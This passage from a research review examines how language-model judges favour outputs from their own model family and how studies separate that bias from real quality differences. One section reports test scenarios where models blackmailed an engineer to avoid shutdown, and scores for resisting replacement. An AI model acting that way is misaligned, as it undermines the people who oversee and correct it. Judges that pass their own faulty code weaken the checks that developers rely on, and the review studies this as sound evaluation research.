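# Self-preference bias when language-model judges grade outputs from their own model family

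## What does it mean for a model judge to favour its own family?

A model judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. It receives a question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and it returns a winner, a number, or a yes or no. Researchers use judges to rank chatbots, choose training examples and check whether a new model behaves as its developers intended. Many judges score text from their own model family higher than other judges score the same text. When the quality of the text does not explain that gap, every measurement that relies on such a judge is skewed in a predictable direction.

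People use model judges despite their flaws because the alternatives are worse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, makes the case for it. Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so a simple program cannot mark the replies, and older automatic measures, which compare a reply with a prepared answer, do badly. Human raters are good but slow and expensive. On a test of 80 questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where both picked a winner, while two human experts agreed with each other in 81%.

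### Three grading formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can strongly affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had the same model answer each question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when both runs agree. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also count a win when one run names a winner and the other ends in a tie. Pairwise comparison takes much more computation as models are added, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

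In direct scoring, the judge reads one answer, without another to compare it to, and gives it a number, say from 1 to 10. This scales well, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores are likely to shift with a different judge. Both direct scoring and pairwise comparison can include a reference solution. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in two orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the plain prompt, but only 3 times out of 20 when it first solved the problem alone and then graded with its own solution in view.

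Rubric grading breaks the verdict into yes/no criteria, and the score is usually the share of criteria that the answer meets, sometimes with weights. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied some criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. Others came from HealthBench, a test of medical chat with 48,562 criteria, where the judge may have to decide whether a reply strikes the right tone. Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, so meeting them lowers the score. They found that judges still favoured their own answers when grading was split into small, separate decisions, even on criteria that a program could check.

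### Leniency and favour

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the Claude, GPT or Qwen models. For example, Pombal and colleagues treat the 27-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 as members of the same family. The boundaries between families are less clear than this definition suggests, because two developers may train on much the same data, or one may train its model on another's output. There is no agreed way to measure this kind of relatedness.

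Self-preference is a judge's extra favour for its own outputs, beyond what their quality warrants. Family preference is the same extra favour for outputs of other models in the judge's family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated family preference by never letting a judge grade its own text. They asked whether a Qwen judge, for example, consistently gives Qwen answers more support than the other judges give those same answers. A Qwen judge and a judge from the Yi family will disagree on some answers, and that alone is not a problem.

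Leniency, by contrast, is a judge's tendency to score everyone high or low, whoever wrote the text. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Four models answer a question, and human raters give each answer 6 out of 10. Two of the models, Alder Large and Alder Small, belong to one family. The other two, Birch and Cedar, are unrelated to them and to each other. Alder Large then judges the answers, and its scores could follow either of two patterns.

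| Writer of the answer | Human raters | Alder Large, if lenient | Alder Large, if partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Large | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Alder Small | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Birch | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Cedar | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The lenient judge scores every model two points too high, but it still ranks the four models equal, as the humans do. The partial judge scores models from other families accurately but adds one point for the other model in its family and two for itself, so it ranks some models above others when the humans rated them all equal. In the terms above, it has a self-preference of two points and a family preference of one. In the first row, where Alder Large grades its own answer, both judges give an 8 against a human 6, so you can't tell them apart from that row alone.

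A real judge can be both lenient and biased. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 7 would mean one point of leniency on top of the same favouritism. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore give leniency, self-preference and family preference separate terms in their statistical model of a judge's scores. They fault some earlier studies for only comparing a judge's marks for itself with human marks, which can make a lenient judge look biased. The same applies to rubrics. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of the criteria its own answers fail, but only 15% of those that other models' answers fail, is favouring itself. If both rates were 30%, it would be careless.

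The four answers in the table are equally good by assumption. In practice, the judge's family may write better answers, so telling a correct verdict from a biased one requires specific methods.

### The first figures, from 2023

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to their 80 questions from six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three smaller open ones. Fifty-eight human experts, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and model judges also graded the pairs. The relevant comparison is between each model's win rate under each model judge and its win rate under the humans, where win rate is the share of decided contests that the model won.

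Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 as judge gave itself a 10% higher win rate than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They called the possible effect "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, but did not conclude that the models showed it, because the data were limited and the differences small. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also gave some other models higher win rates than the humans did, so the higher win rates they gave themselves may just reflect different standards from the humans'. Claude-v1's larger figure warrants extra caution because its verdicts often flipped with the order of the answers.

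They also explained why a cleaner experiment was hard to build. The obvious design is to rewrite an answer in another model's style and see whether the verdict changes. But changing the style tends to change the quality too, so either could explain a different verdict. Spiliopoulou and colleagues later objected on statistical grounds that the 2023 comparison didn't specify how a judge's scores and human scores should relate if there were no bias.

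The 10% and 25% figures are better read as the observation that prompted research into self-preference than as measurements of it, though people still cite them as measurements. That research continues with current methods. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, judges ranked their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 places closer to first, out of eight, than judges from other families did. That average includes answers the judge itself had written, so it mixes self-preference with family preference.

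### One family in three roles

Much of the work on judges concerns league tables, where a biased judge can rank the wrong chatbot first. A less familiar use of judges is in research on dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations, such as admitting mistakes or refusing to deceive. Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they hope for disposition transfer, in which a trained disposition carries over to situations unlike the training examples.

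In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested models by putting them in charge of a task in a fictional company and giving them an opening to do wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 85 million tokens (word fragments) of very similar scenarios, with carefully reasoned answers, reduced the rate to about 1%. Training on only 3 million tokens achieved the same improvement, using conversations in which the model faced no temptation itself but advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, also found that training on scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour beyond the training domains.

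A study of this kind uses a generator, the model that writes the training data, and a student, the model that trains on that data and then takes the tests. Someone or something must also write the test prompts and grade the student's answers.

The generator can do much more than fill in templates. In the advice data of Kutasov and colleagues, Claude models derived principles from Anthropic's written constitution for Claude, invented scenarios to fit them, and drafted and revised the user's message. They then wrote an answer, and a fresh instance of Claude rewrote it to fit the constitution better. Without this last rewrite, the student's rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19%. So the student learned largely from Claude's considered view of a good answer. This is a sensible way to teach, but it also means that a Claude judge later asked whether the student answers well would be grading answers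 modelled on its own family's idea of a good one.

A single model can also do the other two jobs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes a tool that turns a short description of a behaviour into a complete test. One model interprets the description, invents scenarios, plays the user and the surrounding software while the tested model responds, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Users can pick a different model for each stage, but Anthropic states that it used Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage in the published results on 16 models.

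Those results show how hard it is to interpret a score when the judge and the tested model are related. Claude models did best overall, with the newest of them at or near zero on two of the four bad behaviours. They may have behaved best, or a Claude judge may have found their manner reassuring. The judge did not favour its own family on everything, though. On self-preservation, meaning resistance to shutdown or replacement, Claude Opus 4.1 flagged itself in 85% of the transcripts, close to the worst rate of any model. A milder bias could still have affected the other scores without being visible in the chart.

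Studies can avoid relying on one model family for every job. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) taught Llama, Qwen and Gemma students a range of personas and drew the prompts for one of their main tests from conversations with real users. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the preferred answers for the first stage of training and judged the students in that test. No student belonged to the GLM family, but all had learned from GLM text, and a judge's extra favour for such students is a separate problem called preference leakage. The judge had to say which of two traits a reply expressed, which leaves less room for favour than grading quality would. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines handwritten test scenarios with machine-written ones, some of them from Bloom, and people review all the machine-written ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used models from two families,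 GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to write its synthetic training documents.

Still, cost and convenience give teams strong reasons to use one model family. The roughly one billion tokens of synthetic text for *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $500, a price no human writer could match. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to design and produce four test suites, and a team that already has one model running in its pipeline has little reason to set up a second.

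Researchers also want to use the best model available. Kutasov and colleagues used the frontier model of the time for each step in generating their prompts. To choose a judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 candidates with those labels. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement on the order), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75, while GPT-5 reached only 0.47. This is a good reason to pick Opus, though weaker than it looks. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, they had refined the grading instructions by studying where Claude judges went wrong, which probably helped the Claude models score highest. Forty transcripts is also a small sample for detecting a slight bias towards a judge's own family, and a judge with such a bias could still have a high overall correlation.

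Suppose a study reports that a student admitted its mistakes in 50% of test situations before training and in 70% afterwards, and that the generator, the author of the tests and the judge all came from one family. General leniency cannot easily explain the rise, because a lenient judge is lenient both times. Favour for the family's way of writing could explain some of it, since training has moved the student towards that style. The 20-point rise may therefore combine a change in the student's behaviour with inflation, the part that comes from the grading. The common remedy is a mixed panel, in which several judges from different families grade the same answers and the researchers average their verdicts or take a vote. It is hard to know whether the panel has removed the inflation, though, because its members may have trained on one another's text and a trustworthy outside verdict is seldom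 available.

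## How can bias be told apart from a correct verdict that the family's text is better?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right. If a model solves 90% of a set of mathematics problems and its rival solves 40%, the model's answers deserve to win most comparisons, and an accurate judge will pick them even if the judge is the same model. The share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself is therefore not evidence of bias unless the share it deserved is also known.

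The raw gap between a judge's scores for its own outputs and for other models' outputs can mislead, even with current models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200. Every model then scored every set from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen it. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher on average than other models' sets. The gap was 0.86 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.7. But nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's sets among the best, so at least part of Kimi's gap may reflect the quality of its sets rather than self-preference.

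### Reference labels

The most direct way to tell them apart is to check the judge against a reference label, which is a verdict from humans, a program or outside models. Programs give the most reliable labels. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy only on pairs where exactly one answer was correct.

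Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the task. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answer in these comparisons, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

The 97% is less reassuring than it sounds, because when only one of two answers is correct, it usually comes from the stronger model. A strong judge that always voted for itself would therefore still do well on this measure. Cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the rival's is correct are more informative. In those cases, Llama-3.3-70B chose its own answer 34% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time, averaged over the seven rivals. A strong model rarely gets a problem wrong that a weak rival gets right, so some of those averages rest on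 very few cases.

No program can mark an open-ended answer, so researchers often use outside models as the standard. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none related to the judges under test. Its bias score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the three outside models give it. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while the outside models gave it 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen only 50.0%, which made Llama the more biased of the two. Comparing the two judges only with each other would suggest instead that Qwen favours itself.

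The weak point of this method is its standard, the average verdict of three outside models. Averaging helps if the models' own biases are small or point in different directions, as Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues assume. It doesn't reduce a bias that all three share, such as one toward long answers, though the researchers limited answer length to reduce that particular problem. They also checked the outside verdicts against human ones on 100 questions. The outside models gave the stronger of two Llama models 66% of the wins and the human annotators gave it 63%, but the models and annotators agreed on only 74 of the questions. A three-point error in the standard would be larger than the bias the method found in several big models.

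### Two errors in one number

A single difference between two win rates also hides what kind of mistake the judge makes. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split it into two parts. Their formula needs three quantities:

- Acc is the share of contests in which the reference label favours the judge's own answer.
- LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in the contests it deserves to win.
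- ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability in the contests it deserves to lose.

The judge's total vote for itself is Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP. Bias is that total minus the share it deserved, which is Acc. Rearranging gives:

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The first term is the share of contests in which the judge votes for its own output when that output should lose, and the second is the share in which it votes against its own output when that output should win. Suppose there are 100 contests, with Acc at 0.6, ILSP at 0.4 and LSP at 0.9. The judge's output should lose 40 contests, but the judge votes for it in 16 of them, so the first term is 0.16. Its output should win the other 60, but the judge votes against it in 6, so the second term is 0.06. The bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, and the judge's output wins 70 contests when it should have won 60.

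Since one term is subtracted from the other, a judge that makes many errors can have a measured bias of zero. With ILSP at 0.3 and LSP at 0.8, both terms equal 0.12. The judge gets 24 contests in 100 wrong, 12 in its own favour and 12 against, so it still gives itself the correct number of wins.

The opposite problem, finding bias where there is none, is worse for measuring self-preference. If a judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones and votes at random, its LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, so its measured bias is 0.5 − Acc. If its own answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, the formula gives a bias of 0.42, although the judge has no preference. Something like this probably happened with the smallest model that Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-0.5B, judging its answers against those of the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B, had a bias score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter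 Qwen scored 2.1. They concluded that larger models are less biased, but the same scores would appear if larger models were only better at telling good answers from bad ones.

Even perfect reference labels would show only that the judge was wrong. A judge that wrongly prefers its own output may be favouring it, or may be unable to tell which output is better.

### The same answer under different judges

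Another approach, which needs no reference label, is to have different judges grade the same answer. Every competent judge should rate a good answer highly. If the model that wrote the answer, or another model in its family, rates it higher than the other judges do, the difference must come from something other than quality that all the judges can detect.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares how models rank their own answers with how other models rank the same answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. For each answer, the paper subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places closer to first than the other models did. Writing excellent answers does not by itself increase this difference, because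 the other models rank those answers highly too.

Rankings also prevent a judge from being lenient, because it can put only one answer first. With scores, a judge that is lenient towards every answer can appear to favour its own family. A second subtraction corrects for this by taking the judge's excess on other families' answers away from its excess on its own family's. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, did this for AI agents in customer service and similar jobs. They compared scores from Claude Opus 4.8 with scores from GPT-5.5 and found that the Claude judge favoured Claude agents by an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

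Chae and colleagues made a similar correction to the story-element scores, using a statistical model that estimates how severe each judge is and how good each model's sets are. They also found that two of the ten judges gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. Without those two, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero. The judges could still be biased towards their own writing, because the sets consisted of ready-made sentences from the shared list and so contained none of the judge's own style. An average near zero can also hide differences between judges, and the effect varied a lot when Chae and colleagues allowed it to differ by judge.

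### Rows and columns

Awuni and colleagues show how easily a study can make the wrong comparison even when it has all the data it needs. They used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). On each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. A win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, and P(j,c) is the average score that judge family j gives to candidate family c. The results form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so the four averages in each row add up to 2.

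They describe each cell as a sum of four parts:

P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average of 0.5, and a_j is judge j's general generosity, which is zero in this design because every row has the same total. The strength of candidate family c is b_c, and γ_jc is the extra support that judge j gives candidate c. Family preference is the value of γ when the judge and candidate belong to the same family. By convention, the four values of b add up to zero, as do the values of γ in every row and column.

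The obvious way to test a family f is to read along its row and see whether the judge supports its own family more than it supports the others. In that comparison μ and a_f cancel. What remains is b_f + γ_ff, minus the average of b and γ for the other three candidates. Since all four values of b add up to zero, the other three must average −b_f/3, and the same holds for γ. The result is:

Row contrast = 4/3 · (b_f + γ_ff)

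This contains b_f, the family's strength, so a judge from a strong family will look biased and one from a weak family will look fair.

Reading down the column avoids the problem. The candidate stays the same, and the comparison is between the support it gets from its own family's judge and the average it gets from the other three judges. Now b_f is present on both sides and cancels:

Column contrast = 4/3 · γ_ff

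The data show how much this matters. (Small mismatches in the table come from rounding.)

| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average support for other families | Row contrast | Other judges' average support for this family | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.058 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
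| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks perfectly fair when compared by row, but they are identical by column. Their row contrasts differ because Qwen wrote the best answers of the four families, which adds 0.084 to its contrast, and Yi wrote the worst, which subtracts 0.080. The Yi judge gave its own family slightly less than half the points, but the other judges gave those answers even fewer.

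Averaged over the four families, a candidate gets 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's judge than from the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Rows and columns give the same overall average because the strengths sum to zero. So a study that used the row contrast could correctly find that family preference exists and estimate its average size, but misidentify which families show it.

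The column contrast can't fully separate bias from quality. If a Qwen judge supports Qwen answers more than other judges do, it may be biased, or it may be responding to a real merit that the others miss. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The team dropped one annotator under rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. In a regression on the matched data, answers from the judge's own family had about 45% higher odds of support (a coefficient of 0.370). Adding the human verdict as a measure of quality barely changed the coefficient, which rose to 0.382. If the judge's extra support had reflected merits that the humans also saw, the coefficient should have shrunk.

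This is decent evidence, though the human labels are noisy because the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs. Both annotators could also have missed a merit, as the three models could. The study covers older open models and includes no tasks that a program can check. Within those limits the result holds up well. It was nearly the same when the judges ran at higher numerical precision, and it stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, although its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

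Part of that range comes from judges whose choices depend on the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases, which the analysis records as ties. This protects the estimate from order effects but discards any family preference in those cases. Among the cases where the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. That figure is no better an estimate of the true effect, because the more consistent judges, especially Qwen, contribute more of those cases.

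Awuni and colleagues also found that much of the family effect is associated with how predictable the text is to the judge, and that changing the models on the judging panel can change which model ranks first.

### Another model's wrong answer

Neither approach fully deals with the confused judge from the earlier example. Roytburg and colleagues address this case with a control group. They start with a question where the judge's own answer lost to a rival's according to the reference label. They then find a third model, called a proxy, whose answer to the same question also lost to that rival's, and have the judge compare those two answers. The question is just as hard for the judge and the correct verdict is the same, but the judge is no longer grading its own text. They measure self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer minus the probability that it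 votes for the proxy's.

They reran four earlier experiments this way, including those of both Chens, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. In the other cases, the judge chose bad answers about as often when another model had written them.

Qwen2.5-0.5B is the clearest example. It had a bias score of 41.7 points, but it was in effect choosing at random. Against Llama-3.1-70B, it voted for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' losing answers 50.0% of the time.

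| Judge and task | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for proxies' losing answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

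The 10.4% matches a plain average over 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the GPT summaries, and negative results offset positive ones in that average. In about half of all the tests, the judge still favoured its own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin, so the table does not support the conclusion that self-preference is nearly always an illusion. The effect is concentrated in certain judges, especially the larger Qwen models, and for them it can be around 20 points. Some of these estimates rest on small samples, and the one for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics comes from 20 problems.

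The correction also changes how effective a popular remedy, step-by-step reasoning, appears to be. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers much less often when they reasoned first. For Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, the rate fell from 59.5% to 27.0%. But measured against proxies, the same judge's self-preference rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 points with it. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate in general without making it fairer to other models.

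### Doubts about the GPT reversal

The most surprising results come from news summaries, where Roytburg and colleagues repeated an influential experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own losing summaries 47% to 50% of the time, and for other models' losing summaries 67% to 70% of the time. Self-preference reversed in both models and on both sets of articles.

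GPT-4 may not have been biased against its own summaries. The proxies for GPT-4 were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models, and their losing summaries may have been better than its own. Two wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be fairly compared because they are equally wrong, but two summaries that both lost to a third may still differ a lot in quality.

The source of the labels could bias the result in the same direction. GPT-5 decided which summaries had lost, and it belongs to the same family as the two judges. If GPT-5 favored GPT text, a GPT-4 summary had to be quite poor to lose, while a decent Llama summary could lose more easily. The match would then pair GPT-4's worst summaries with the proxies' ordinary ones. Roytburg and colleagues tuned GPT-5's instructions against a small set of human verdicts, but that would not necessarily remove this bias.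 The safe reading is that the original evidence for self-preference in these two models does not hold up under the control, and that the negative numbers are hard to interpret.

### Proxies from the judge's own family

The method can also underestimate the bias if the proxy is from the judge's own family. In the invented example from the previous section, Alder Large gave itself two extra points and its relative Alder Small one extra point. The method would find the full two points if Birch were the proxy, but only one if Alder Small were, because the subtraction removes the extra point that both Alder models receive.

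None of the proxies for the GPT judges came from their own family. In their other experiments, Roytburg and colleagues allowed proxies from the judge's family, so a Qwen judge's vote for its own wrong answer could be compared with its vote for another Qwen model's wrong answer. In such cases, subtracting the baseline removes family preference along with the confusion it was meant to remove.

Leaving the judge's relatives out of the proxies raised the mean difference from 0.0197 to 0.0227, an increase of about 0.3 percentage points. The change is small and in the direction one would expect if judges slightly favour their relatives. But it is an average over many judges, some with negative values, so it cannot rule out a larger effect in one family. Studies of family preference should use proxies from outside the family from the start.

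Other ways of choosing proxies gave broadly similar results overall, but the estimates for individual judges changed. Roytburg and colleagues tried using only proxies that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the estimate for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 4.4 to 13.5 points, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 to 7.9.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design that needs no wrong answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as equally good if their average scores are within 0.25 of each other. Bias is how often a judge picks its own answer over an equally good one, in both orders, minus how often it picks a given answer when two other models wrote the equally good pair. LongCat-Flash picked its own answer 74% of the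 time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer less often than its baseline, 19% against 42%.

The second subtraction corrects for judges that choose mostly by the order of the answers, but the method still requires the paired answers to be equal in quality. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 about half the time, so they are only a rough measure of equal quality. If the scoring models overrate Claude's answers, Claude would appear biased against its own answers merely because it disagreed with those scores.

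### Which method answers which question

In the results above, Qwen2.5-72B rates its own answers slightly too harshly, picks its own wrong answer 86% of the time, and has a 20-point self-preference. These results differ partly because the tasks differ, but also because they measure different things. The first is a net total in which undeserved wins and undeserved losses cancel. The second covers only comparisons that the judge's own answer should lose, and it includes mistakes the judge would have made about any model's answer. The third excludes those mistakes.

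| Method | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference label from a program | Whether the judge's vote for itself was correct | Whether a wrong vote came from favour or confusion; any task without a checkable answer |
| Reference label from outside models | The same, for open-ended answers | Tastes and errors that the outside models share |
| Same answer, different judges | Extra support from the writer or its family | Whether the family's judge sees a real merit; any favour that the outside judges share |
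| Proxy with an equally wrong answer | Favour for the judge's own text beyond its general errors | Family preference, if the proxies are relatives; differences in quality between two losing answers |

The column contrast is the easiest of these to use in a study of disposition transfer, because it only requires judges from other families to grade the same student's answers. But if those judges also learned from the generator's text, the contrast may be too small.

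## How large is the bias in current judges?

Estimates of the bias in current judges range from almost nothing to a factor of 20. Much of that spread comes from the units, since some studies compare error rates while others count points on a score or places in a ranking. A bias that looks huge in one unit can look small in another. Most of the evidence concerns the quality of answers, such as whether code works or medical advice is sound. There is less evidence about conduct, such as whether a model refuses to help with something harmful, which is what matters for studies of disposition transfer.

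### Failed code that the judge passes

The most detailed figures come from Pombal and colleagues, who tested rubric grading with twelve judges: three Gemma 3 models, two Llama 4 models, three Qwen 3 models, the related models GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. All twelve also wrote answers, so each judge graded its own answers as well as those from related and unrelated models.

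Their measure looks only at criteria that an answer fails according to the reference label. The false-pass rate is the share of those failed criteria that the judge marks as met, and the measure of self-preference is a ratio of two such rates:

Ratio = (false-pass rate on the judge's own answers) / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' answers)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator excludes other models from the judge's family. A second version measures family preference by putting those models, but not the judge itself, in the numerator.

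The largest ratios come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems with about 5,700 tests and treated each test as a yes/no criterion. The judge has to predict whether a program passes each test, and running the program shows whether the prediction is correct.

| Judge | False passes on own failed tests | False passes on unrelated models' failed tests | Difference (points) | Ratio |
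|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 15.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.8 |

As judges, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku each pass 38% of the tests that their own outputs failed. Their ratios are 20 and 1.7 because GPT-5 passes less than 2% of the tests that unrelated models failed, while Haiku passes 22%. The ratio divides by this error rate on other models' work, so it rises as a judge makes fewer mistakes there. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Ranking the judges by the difference between the two error rates instead would put Llama 4 Maverick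 second, although its ratio is only 1.3.

The effect on a final score is smaller still. GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, and as judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, which adds a little over 2 percentage points to its own score. It wrongly passed about 25 tests for the average unrelated model, worth 0.4 points, so its net advantage is roughly 1.8 points. Claude Sonnet wrongly passed 253 of its own tests and 165 for the average unrelated model, a net advantage of about 1.5 points. Both calculations ignore passed tests that the judge marked as failed. GPT-5's bias ratio of 20 and Claude Sonnet's ratio of 1.8 therefore produce nearly the same advantage in the final score.

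The ratio is a better warning, though, for someone who wants to find failures. A developer who relied on GPT-5 to catch faults in GPT-5's code would miss more than a third of the failed tests, and could not tell this from GPT-5's excellent record on other models' code.

### Are GPT-5's failures just harder to spot?

A strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be subtle, and any judge might miss them. Pombal and colleagues used the average accuracy of all twelve judges on each solution to estimate how hard it was to grade. By this measure, GPT-5 was grading harder cases when it graded itself. Of its failed tests, 65% belonged to solutions that the judges graded with less than 70% accuracy, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model.

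Comparing only solutions of similar difficulty lowered GPT-5's ratio without removing it. The ratio was 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4 in three middle bands of difficulty, and in an easier band GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failed tests. A stricter check used only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet's (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8), and 12.3 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen 3 235B's (6.5 to 39). Each comparison rests on fewer than 250 tests, and the intervals are wide. Difficulty explains part of the factor of 20, but the remaining factor of 3 or more is hard to explain by difficulty.

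The checks do not establish whether the remaining difference is favouritism. GPT-5 may misread a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it grades one. It would then pass its own faulty program and reject a rival's program that fails for another reason, even with no preference for its own text. The results for models from the same family fit this explanation about as well as they fit family preference. GPT-oss-120B passed GPT-5's failed tests at 9.0 times the rate for unrelated models, compared with 6.0 times for its own, and GPT-5 passed GPT-oss's failures at 11.9 times the unrelated rate. The two Claude judges had family ratios of 1.6 and 1.7, close to their ratios for themselves. Roytburg and colleagues' comparison of identical wrong answers addresses shared misreadings more directly, but its results were mixed.

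### Simple instructions, and the effect of the format

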